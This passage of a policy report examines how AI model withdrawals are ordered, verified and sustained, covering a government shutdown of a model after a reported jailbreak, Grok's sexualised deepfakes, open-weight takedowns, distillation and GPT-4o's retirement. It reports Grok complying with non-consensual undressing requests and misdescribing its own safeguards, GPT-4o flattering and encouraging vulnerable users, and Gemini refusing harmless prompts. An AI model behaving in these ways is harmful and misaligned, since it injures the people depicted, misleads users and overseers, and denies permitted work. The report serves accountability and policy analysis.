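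The framework was still secret in October. In a Lawfare article, Adam Conner, who also wrote the think tank's analysis, listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). A developer in Europe therefore cannot look up whether an American model it is about to build on might be withheld or cut off.

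The administration still prefers agreements to rules. On 29 September it announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the decision to work with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is not binding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). In December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. An auditor may find a reason to withdraw a model, but a company that ignored the advice would be breaking only a voluntary promise.

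Congress may replace this arrangement with a law. In September, Senator John Kennedy was preparing an AI "kill switch" bill, but no vote had been scheduled on it or on two rival proposals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

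| Law or proposal | Main power over models | How it would judge them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Evaluation by the Commission or experts it appoints | In force |
| US export controls | Require a licence for foreign access | No public test | Used in June 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Bill |
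| FRONTIER Act | Block dangerous models | Independent verification organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Block release and issue emergency halting orders | Government evaluators inside companies, applying federal standards | Discussion draft |

Blocking a release disrupts developers much less than recalling a model, because nobody has yet built on the unreleased model. But a power to block releases cannot replace a power to recall models, because users will always find things that testers missed. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, noted that American and British officials had both reviewed Fable before its launch, yet the Amazon report still took the government by surprise.

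The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing for this situation. It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. For much of that time, the secretary could stop a model without the evaluators and standards meant to show when this is justified. Hashim and colleagues criticise the delay because AI is advancing so quickly. The delay would also leave developers exposed to the kind of unexplained order that removed Fable.

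### The argument over an emergency power

Few critics of the order wanted the government to have no power at all. Anthropic repeated on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. A company loses revenue and customers when it withdraws its best model, so it has a reason to believe the more comforting explanation of a jailbreak.

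The case for acting quickly is that a provider can switch a hosted model back on, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital. If a shutdown would cost customers $50 million and prevent an attack that would cost $10 billion, it would be worth ordering if the chance of the attack were above 0.5%. The government should therefore sometimes shut down a model that later turns out to be safe. But this calculation assumes that the shutdown would stop the attack. If the attacker could use GPT-5.5 instead, customers would lose $50 million and the attack would be no less likely. This is why Anthropic's comparison with weaker models matters, and an official could have asked for a version of it before signing the order.

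*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares jailbreaks to ordinary software flaws, which companies patch without taking the product off the market. It objects to letting the government stop an AI company whenever someone reports a vulnerability. The comparison works for minor jailbreaks but is less convincing for a universal one, because a jailbroken hacking model endangers people other than its users, which a flaw in a word processor usually doesn't.

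Other critics worried about political misuse. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models, and the two were in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the order was another attempt to hurt the company. There is no direct proof of this, and Amazon's report gives the government a different motive. But Commerce could not easily rebut the suspicion because it did not publish its reasons. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use the same secrecy to hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own.

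The disagreement is therefore largely about safeguards. Anthropic wants a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wants independent testing so that nobody has to rely on the companies' accounts. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so that companies could tell in advance whether they were affected. None of these proposals would require the government to publish a working jailbreak before the provider had fixed it.

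The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress in October appears stricter about when the government may act. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

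The two proposals differ on when a court would review a restriction. Under the think tank's approach, Commerce could have restricted Fable on the Friday evening but would then have had to defend the decision before a judge, probably against evidence from Anthropic's tests of weaker models. Under Anthropic's bill, Fable would have stayed online until the government persuaded the court, and the government might well have failed to do that with a report about flaws that Haiku could also find.

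## Checking whether the capability is gone

Anyone with an API key could verify the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, because every request to the model began to fail. Most withdrawals are harder to check. The provider may remove one function from a model that keeps running, or restrict the model in only some products.

An outsider has to check whether the capability is gone from every product the provider runs, whether copies survive elsewhere, and whether harm fell or users moved to substitutes. A withdrawal can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, Microsoft removed emotion scores from Azure, but Amazon kept selling its own.

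### Three ways to reach Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence). In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Most of the people were women, and some were children. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

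Users could reach the image generator in three ways, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports an investigation under the country's privacy law. They could mention the @Grok account in a thread on X, and it would post the picture there publicly. They could also use the Grok on X chatbot inside X, or Grok's own app and website, which xAI runs separately from X. Pictures from the chatbot and the app stay private unless the user shares a link.

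X first restricted Grok's public account, limiting its image generation to paying subscribers on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the next day that the separate Grok app still generated images for free.

On 14 January X announced that it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. X also promised to block pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, both through the account and in Grok on X, but only in places where such pictures are illegal, which it did not name (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Neither measure covered the app, the website or the API that xAI sells to developers.

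xAI later told the Canadian commissioner that it had blocked sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images of identifiable people) on the @Grok account on 8 January, and had applied the same measures to the other two routes on 14 January. But on 22 January Conger and colleagues reported that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. Both accounts could be true if xAI had installed a filter that worked badly.

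The public @Grok account did improve. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, draws on 20,000 images that the group collected from the account between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

The fall in the sexualised share suggests that a filter was working on that route, because the paywall alone probably did not cause it. Paying users had made 22% of the pictures before the paywall and made almost all of them afterwards. If they had carried on as before, the paywall would have cut the number of pictures by 78% but left the sexualised share about the same, unless free users had been asking for different things.

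| Route | Who sees the picture | Restriction in January 2026 | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | Everyone who can see the thread | Paying users only; no edits of real people in revealing clothing | Minimal-attire share fell from about half to under 10% |
| Grok on X | The user, unless they share a link | Blocked where illegal; wider measures according to xAI | No separate figures |
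| App and website | The user, unless they share a link | The same wider measures according to xAI | Still made sexual images on 22 January |

The routes were also connected. In late December xAI had added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X that opened the standalone website. Restricting only the @Grok account would not have stopped someone from editing a photograph from X on that website.

### The Reuters test

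Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok just after X's announcement. They submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another, asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, and told Grok that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had also told it that the person was especially vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 requests.

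The reporters also tried identical or nearly identical prompts on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused every time.

Grok's success rate fell from 82% to 67%, a difference of 14 points. With so few requests, chance could produce a gap of that size. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one pair of samples to another, is:

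√(0.82 × 0.18 / 55 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 43) ≈ 0.088

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 17 points, on either side of the difference, from roughly −3 to +32 points. Grok may have become slightly worse between the two rounds or a great deal better, so the test gives no clear evidence of improvement. There is good evidence that Grok was still failing, because the interval for the January 27–28 round alone is about 53% to 81%, and even the low end means it was meeting more than half of requests like these. Reuters would have needed about 140 requests in each round to reliably detect a real fall from 82% to 67%.

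These intervals assume independent requests drawn at random, and the reporters' requests were neither. The reporters wrote the prompts themselves, so the 82% does not estimate how often Grok complied with users in general. Some requests followed up on earlier ones in the same conversation, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show. The later round also had 12 fewer prompts, so it was not an exact repeat of the earlier one, and a different mix of requests could change the rate even if Grok stayed the same.

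The choice of photographs may also have mattered, since six of the nine reporters were men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes safeguards that stopped the more obvious requests and, as its title indicates, may have protected women better. If so, the Reuters figures overstate the failure rate for photographs of women. A better test would report results for men and women separately.

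Grok refused or failed to complete 24 requests, but it described only seven of them as inappropriate. In others it returned a generic error, gave no response or drew somebody else. A tester who counts every failed request as a working safeguard will overestimate how well the restriction works, because an error may disappear on the next attempt.

The rivals' perfect record doesn't show that they would always refuse. If a chatbot refuses 55 requests out of 55, its true rate of compliance could still be as high as about 5%, which would mean 50,000 pictures from a million similar requests. A newsroom can prove that a capability remains with one success, but it can't run enough tests by hand to prove that the capability is gone. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 refusals in a row.

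The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sexual acts, which US law may treat differently, so their results do not cover the most serious images.

### Later tests and the regulators' findings

Desmarais reported in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that users could avoid the January restrictions by going to Grok's website. On 19 January AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This finding confirms that the website still made sexual images, including deepfakes of politicians. It does not give a failure rate for the restrictions, because xAI had openly offered adult content since the previous summer and many of the images may have shown invented adults.

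When Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image the next day, Grok replied that xAI had blocked such pictures. A chatbot's description of its own safeguards is poor evidence that they work, since it can give the same reply whether or not the filter stops the next request.

By spring, fewer of the images were appearing on X, but they had not stopped. NewsX's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Under Fire* cites an NBC News review that found dozens posted publicly on X within a month, down from the millions of early January. But the reviewers could find only public posts.

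The Canadian commissioner could demand answers from the companies but learned little more. X said in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not give a baseline. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the AI Forensics sample, in which the share of people in minimal attire fell by more than four-fifths.

One possible explanation is that X got better at finding violations. Suppose it caught 30% of 1,000 violations in one week and 60% of 250 in a later week. Its count would fall by half, from 300 to 150, while the real number fell by three-quarters. If a company instead gets worse at finding violations, its count can make a decline look larger than it is. A count of violations is therefore of little use without an estimate of how many the company missed.

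xAI gave the commissioner no figures on whether its measures had worked in the standalone app, and said it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes there. X reported removing 126 posts after complaints from users in Canada, but that number includes only posts that someone saw and reported.

In June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found the complaint well-founded and unresolved. The commissioner had recommended suspending Grok's image model on every product until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, saying that new filters and tighter limits on free users made a suspension unnecessary, but they agreed to yearly independent audits covering all three routes. In a news release, the commissioner called for the power to issue fines and binding orders.

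Regulators elsewhere are still investigating. The European Commission announced an inquiry on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats the case as undecided in December and notes that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. In Britain, Ofcom, the media regulator, must let X respond to any provisional decision before making a final one.

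The law a regulator applies affects which route it examines. AI Forensics argued in January that the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, did not cover Grok's own app and website, so xAI could keep a harmful function there while X came under pressure. Vergnolle reads the Act more broadly and concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that X had to assess. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, may matter more because it targets the tools themselves.

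The gap between the routes has also reached the courts. On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports Virginia's claim that X's January statements were misleading because the app and website could still make sexualised images. The company replied that it tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards.

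A group of US state attorneys general had made a stricter request, asking how xAI would ensure that Grok was "no longer capable" of producing such images, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's description of their letter. A filter would not meet that request, taken literally, because it blocks the images but leaves the model able to produce them. A test through the app cannot show whether the model has lost the ability or a filter is blocking the output. That requires testing the model with its filters off, which only xAI can arrange.

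### Models pulled after their weights were published

When a provider has published a model's weights, an outsider also has to look for surviving copies. Three withdrawals by Microsoft and Google had quite different results.

In April 2024 a Microsoft team released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took it down within about a day. The team said it had accidentally skipped a toxicity test that Microsoft required before release. By then people had downloaded two of the models, whose licence permitted redistribution. They uploaded copies to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Commercial hosts began selling access to the larger model, which stayed in general use after Microsoft removed its page.

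VibeVoice, which Microsoft published in August 2025, turns a script into long recordings of several speakers and can imitate a voice from a sample. In early September Microsoft disabled the page that held the code, saying it had found people using the tool in ways it had not intended. The larger model also disappeared from Microsoft's page on Hugging Face, though the smaller one stayed. Other users had already copied the code and both models, and they posted their copies online. Microsoft later reopened its code page without the original speech-generation software.

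Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. In November 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, and said that it had never meant Gemma for consumers' factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through the API or download the weights.

| Model | What the company removed | What stayed available |
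|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 | The official weights | Copies on Hugging Face and commercial hosting |
| VibeVoice | The code and the larger model | The smaller official model, and copies of the rest |
| Gemma | Access through AI Studio | The API and the official weights |

Google's action made sense for the problem it described, since people were more likely to come across Gemma on a website than to download it. Microsoft removed VibeVoice to address deliberate misuse, but people who want to imitate someone's voice have a reason to look for a copy. The removal may have stopped casual users who would not look for one, though nobody has published a count.

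Taking down weights can inconvenience honest developers more than anyone else. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working until their owners pointed them to a copy. People who had already downloaded the files were unaffected.

An investigator can search for surviving copies of the original file by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. This finds only exact copies, because a version that someone has compressed to run on a laptop, or trained further for another purpose, has a different hash. Such a version may keep the same ability. To find these versions, the investigator has to run each model likely to be derived from the original on the withdrawn task, and will still miss copies that nobody has put online.

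A surviving copy may also be more dangerous than the original, because attackers can strip out its safeguards. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) therefore want the US government to develop tests for open models on the assumption that the built-in safeguards will fail.

### Distillation

A capability can also survive in a model that contains none of the original weights. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model, the teacher, and saves the answers. The developer then trains another model, the student, to give similar answers to the same prompts. This doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so even a hosted model can serve as a teacher.

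In March 2023, Stanford researchers used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500. They then trained a small model from Meta on these examples for less than $100 and called the result Alpaca. Within days they took down its public demonstration, citing costs and the shortcomings of their content filters, but left the examples and the training code online. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024. This stopped anyone from collecting new answers from it but had no effect on the 52,000 already saved, or on models trained with them.

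Gudibande and colleagues (2023) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that student models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style much better than its factual accuracy, and improved mainly on tasks that those answers covered well. This is only partly reassuring for a provider that withdraws a dangerous capability, because someone who wants one narrow skill can collect answers about just that skill.

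An investigator can estimate how much a student model gained from distillation by comparing its test scores with those of the teacher and the student's own earlier version. Suppose the earlier version solves 5% of a set of tasks, the distilled student 60% and the teacher 80%. Distillation would have closed 55 points of a 75-point gap, or about 73%. The investigator would also have to rule out other training data as the source of the gain, and would need the teacher's scores from before the shutdown. A provider could help by running the tests before it withdraws a dangerous model and keeping the results.

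### Estimating the harm prevented

Even a complete withdrawal prevents little harm if users can easily get the same thing elsewhere. Police departments that bought face recognition from specialist vendors lost nothing when Amazon paused its sales, for instance. The quantity to estimate is:

harm prevented = harm expected without the withdrawal − harm that remained − harm that moved to substitutes

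The expected harm is hard to estimate because companies usually act at the height of a scandal. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk drew attention to the feature on 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. If interest had faded to its earlier level, the number of images would have dropped by 93% without any restrictions. Comparing a quiet week in February with the first week of January will therefore overstate the restrictions' effect.

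X promised to block certain pictures only in places where they were illegal, so a researcher could estimate the block's effect by comparing those places with others. Suppose complaints per million users fell from 100 to 30 where X had applied the block and from 100 to 60 elsewhere. The block would then account for about 30 of the 70-point fall, because complaints fell by 40 points even without it. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that complaints would have changed by the same amount in both groups if there had been no block. Researchers would also have to record where the person who made each image lived, because someone outside the blocked area can target a victim inside it. X has not said where the block applies, so nobody outside the company can make the comparison.

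Grok's users had substitutes, since websites and apps for making sexual deepfakes existed long before 2025. But those tools had produced nothing visible on this scale. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest such forums, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Counts of videos and pictures are not directly comparable, and a forum shows only what people chose to share. Even so, the contrast suggests that many people used Grok because it was free, easy and already at hand, and that some of them would not have looked for another tool.

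Committed abusers are more likely to move to other tools. *Grok'd*, by the research group Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse in data from 7 January. It also found far less visible abuse from ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which have basic safeguards, so users blocked on Grok may not have found an equally convenient mainstream replacement. On X itself, however, Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, a piece for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the problem of AI-made sexual images went well beyond Grok. It adds that X blocked the group's research.

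The next table uses a hypothetical case. A restriction stops 90% of the abusive pictures made with a product, and users remake 30% of the blocked pictures with another tool. The original product posts pictures publicly, so an average of 100 people see each one, compared with ten for each picture from the other tool.

| Illustrative weekly figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made with the product | 10,000 | 1,000 |
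| Pictures remade with another tool | 0 | 2,700 |
| Total pictures | 10,000 | 3,700 |
| Total views | 1,000,000 | 127,000 |

The provider could truthfully announce a 90% reduction on its own product. The number of pictures fell by 63% and the number of views by 87%. If users remade every blocked picture, there would be as many pictures as before but still 81% fewer views. Which figure matters depends on the harm. Fewer views help someone whose colleagues might have seen the picture, but they don't help a blackmail victim if only the blackmailer has it.

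Disasters such as an attack on a power grid are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence that withdrawing a model helped. Researchers can instead give one group of testers the withdrawn model and a similar group the best tool still available, and set both groups the same tasks in a closed environment. If 60% succeed with the withdrawn model and 45% with the alternative, the withdrawal could stop at most about 15 of every 100 comparable attempts. Anthropic used similar logic when it compared Fable 5 with weaker models.

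### What providers would have to publish

Outsiders can measure the use of a capability fairly well when its outputs are public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X and found 101 sexualised images of children. From this it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Allowing only for sampling error, the total would be between about 19,000 and 28,000, which is precise enough to judge whether a later restriction worked. Nobody outside xAI could draw a similar sample from the Grok app, where pictures are private by default.

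Definitions also have to stay fixed. The Center classed 65% of the images as sexualised and the New York Times at least 41%. The figures differ partly because the newspaper counted only images of women, while the Center also counted men and children. After the January restrictions, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A provider could report a large or a modest improvement depending on which garments it counted as sexualised.

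For a restricted function on a hosted model, the provider would need to publish roughly the following, separately for each product and the API.

| Data | What outsiders could work out from it |
|---|---|
| Dates, products and countries covered by each restriction | Which periods and places to compare |
| Total requests and the share blocked | Whether abuse fell or use of the whole product fell |
| Violations found in a regular random sample of outputs, with the sample size | How much abuse the filters miss |
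| Results of the same hidden test before and after each change | Whether the safeguards improved |
| Harmless requests blocked by mistake | What the restriction costs ordinary users |
| Number of blocked accounts that stopped trying, kept trying or left | How many users may have moved to substitutes |

The account figures would still not show where people went. To find out, researchers would need data from the substitute services, and a site built to make sexual deepfakes is unlikely to share it. Web traffic, app downloads and victims' reports to helplines could give a rough indication.

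The provider should publish the rates at which prohibited requests get through but give the exact prompts only to an auditor, because a public list would help people evade the filters. Sampling private pictures means that someone has to look at them, although an automated system could sort most of them first. A monthly sample of 10,000 outputs would be enough to measure common abuse. But if one output in 1,000 broke the rules, the sample would contain about ten violations, and chance alone could make that five one month and 18 the next.

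X and xAI have promised the Canadian commissioner yearly audits that include statistics on how well the safeguards work. An auditor who drew random samples from both the app and X could supply the number that xAI said it had no reliable way to produce.

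## Whether providers carry out withdrawals and keep to them

An auditor can check whether a restriction works, but not whether the provider will impose the next one or keep it when customers complain. That depends largely on what the provider stands to lose. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues listed the main losses. A provider that pulls a model breaks its customers' products, which hurts the provider's reputation. It loses revenue while the model is down and business to less careful competitors, and some customers may never return. If its contracts did not reserve the right to withdraw the model, customers may sue.

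### A rule for a provider that counts only costs

A provider that cared only about money would withdraw a capability when:

s × b × H > C

H is the harm expected if the capability stays available, and s is the share of that harm that withdrawal would prevent. This share is low when users can easily switch to a substitute. The provider would otherwise have paid for a share b of the prevented harm through lawsuits, fines or lost business. C is the withdrawal's cost to the provider, which grows as customers build on the capability.

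Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capability will cause $100 million of harm over the next year, and that withdrawing it would prevent $30 million of this. The provider would have paid for $6 million of the prevented harm. A month after launch, few products depend on the capability and withdrawal costs the provider $2 million, which is less than the $6 million it saves, so it withdraws. After a year, withdrawal would cost it $20 million, so it keeps selling the capability. Withdrawal would prevent $30 million of harm at either time. Even after subtracting the provider's $20 million, the late withdrawal would be worth $10 million to society, less whatever developers spent on moving to another model.

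If the cost rose steadily between those two dates, it would pass $6 million about three and a half months after launch. After that, the provider would have no financial reason to act on a newly discovered danger of this size.

The next table changes one condition at a time in the one-year case.

| Illustrative case | Harm the provider avoids paying for | Cost of withdrawal | Withdraws? |
|---|---|---|---|
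| No change | $6 million | $20 million | No |
| Liability raises b to 0.7 | $21 million | $20 million | Yes, barely |
| Customers have tested fallbacks | $6 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Provider gives six months' notice | $3 million | $8 million | No |
| All competitors withdraw too | $18 million | $10 million | Yes |

Liability would change a provider's decision only if the provider expected to pay for more than two-thirds of the harm that withdrawal would prevent, but victims often cannot prove which model contributed to their injury. Liability also weakens for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $10 billion helped cause $1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 1% of it.

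Unlike liability to victims, liability to customers discourages withdrawal, which becomes more expensive if a provider must compensate every developer whose product breaks. Contracts that reserve the right to restrict a model would limit this cost. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that these contracts may protect the provider without protecting anyone further down the supply chain, because a developer may promise to maintain a backup and then build a poor one.

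Giving developers notice lowers the cost of a withdrawal because they have time to test a replacement, but the harm continues until the shutdown. In the table, half of the year's harm occurs before the shutdown, so the provider saves only $3 million by withdrawing. Notice suits a capability that does damage slowly, but prepared fallbacks are a better way to reduce the cost when someone is about to use the capability in an attack.

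When competitors withdraw the same capability, users have fewer substitutes, so the provider loses fewer customers. The table assumes that s rises to 0.9 and the cost halves. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that AI companies could pool their losses, as shipowners do in mutual insurance clubs. A fund that covered three-quarters of the $20 million would leave the provider paying $5 million, as in the fallback case. The fund would need rules to stop companies from joining just before they expected to claim.

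The rule leaves out much of what influences providers' real decisions. Employees who think a model is dangerous may resign or speak out, and executives may withdraw it at a loss because they believe it is right. A withdrawal can also help or hurt a provider's reputation, since the public may admire it while developers resent it. The rule also assumes that the provider knows how much harm to expect, which it rarely does.

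### GPT-4o's two removals

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025) reports in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users got no notice, and that the old models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5. One aim was to spare people a confusing menu of models. Many users protested, including some who relied on GPT-4o for creative work or emotional conversation. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for subscribers. On 12 August he added that if OpenAI ever retired the model, it would give "plenty of notice".

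GPT-4o already had a record of harm. OpenAI had undone the April 2025 update that made it excessively flattering, but the earlier version was still too eager to please, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal story in To Vima. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on users' choices between pairs of answers, and people inside the company credited it with large increases in daily use. The model tended to mirror and encourage users. This made people attached to it, so they stood to lose something if it was withdrawn, but it apparently also made the model dangerous for some of them.

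In October Altman said publicly that GPT-4o was harming some users, but that paying adults would keep it, at least for the time being. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. That was fifteen days' notice, much less than the six months that OpenAI's API policy promises for generally available models.

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it had made newer models warmer. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that the company had also found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the lawsuits had forced OpenAI to act. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents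 some of the plaintiffs, accuses OpenAI of knowingly launching a dangerous model to keep up with competitors.

Both sides of the rule had changed since August 2025. The lawsuits had increased the share of the harm that OpenAI might have to pay for, and the cost of removing the model had fallen because most users had moved to GPT-5.2. OpenAI had contributed to that fall after August by limiting GPT-4o to subscribers who paid at least $20 a month and requiring them to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If 500,000 people still used it and one in five cancelled a $20 subscription, OpenAI would lose $2 million a month. In August 2025, by contrast, GPT-4o had been the default for most users of a service that 700 million people used each week.

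More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the second removal, but OpenAI went ahead, while keeping the model available to some customers. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and developers can call it through the API until 14 January 2027. Someone who had become dangerously attached to GPT-4o could therefore look for another company's app that ran it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were building their own versions before the February deadline. The longer deadline for developers makes sense for a program that sorts invoices, where nobody becomes attached to the model, but it is harder to justify for a companion app.

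### Gemini's images and Meta's face recognition

Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people on 22 February 2024, three weeks after launching the feature. Users had found that requests for historical figures produced inaccurate images, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote in a company blog post that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where this was clearly wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts.

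Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a few days later that he hoped to restore the feature within weeks, but it took six months. On 28 August Google announced that images of people would return with a new model, Imagen 3, first for paying users in English. The new version would not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children.

A provider following the rule would have made the same decision. The feature was new and few people depended on it, so the pause did little harm. The embarrassment fell almost entirely on Google, so b was close to one. Google also kept the pause in place longer than it had predicted, which suggests that it was willing to wait for a repair when waiting did little harm.

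Meta announced on 2 November 2021 that it would shut down face recognition on Facebook. More than a third of the site's daily users had turned on the function, which suggested names for people in photographs. Meta promised to delete the stored face templates of more than a billion people. Jerome Pesenti, its vice president for AI, cited public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. He acknowledged that automatic picture descriptions for blind users would no longer name the people shown.

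Liability was probably an important reason for the deletion. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent, and earlier in 2021 a court had approved Facebook's $650 million settlement with users in the state. Outside developers had not built on the tagging function, and Facebook could sell advertising without it. The deletion did not protect Meta from claims about its past conduct, and in July 2024 it agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the same practice.

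Meta brought back face recognition on 21 October 2024, when it announced tests of two new uses. One compared faces in suspected scam advertisements with the profile pictures of celebrities, and the other let people recover a locked account by taking a video selfie. Meta said it would delete the face data after each comparison. It extended the tools to Britain and the European Union in March 2025.

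This reversal was limited, because Pesenti's announcement had named access to a locked account as an acceptable use. Meta was now using face recognition to catch impostors rather than to name people's friends. But in February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to let wearers of its smart glasses identify people they met. An internal document suggested that critics would be busy with other concerns at launch. If the report is accurate, Meta was considering how much criticism the product would attract, and so how much the harm would damage its reputation. Deleting the templates made a return to face recognition slower but did not prevent it, because Meta could still make new templates.

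### Written promises to halt deployment

A company can try to make its future decisions more predictable by writing them down in advance. Many AI companies have done this in frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that helped develop the idea, compares twelve of these frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The table lists some of the promises about deployment.

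| Company | Commitment in December 2025 | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No deployment above a danger threshold until safeguards are adequate | Amazon's own evaluations |
| Google DeepMind | Deployment only at an acceptable level of risk | Internal review, which may consider how well comparable models are secured |
| Meta | No release of a high-risk model | Whether the model gives significant help towards a catastrophe |
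| Microsoft | A pause in development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | Microsoft's own judgment |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe risks before deployment | The chief executive or a delegate, who may accept the remaining risk |
| xAI | Answers to fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | xAI's internal test |

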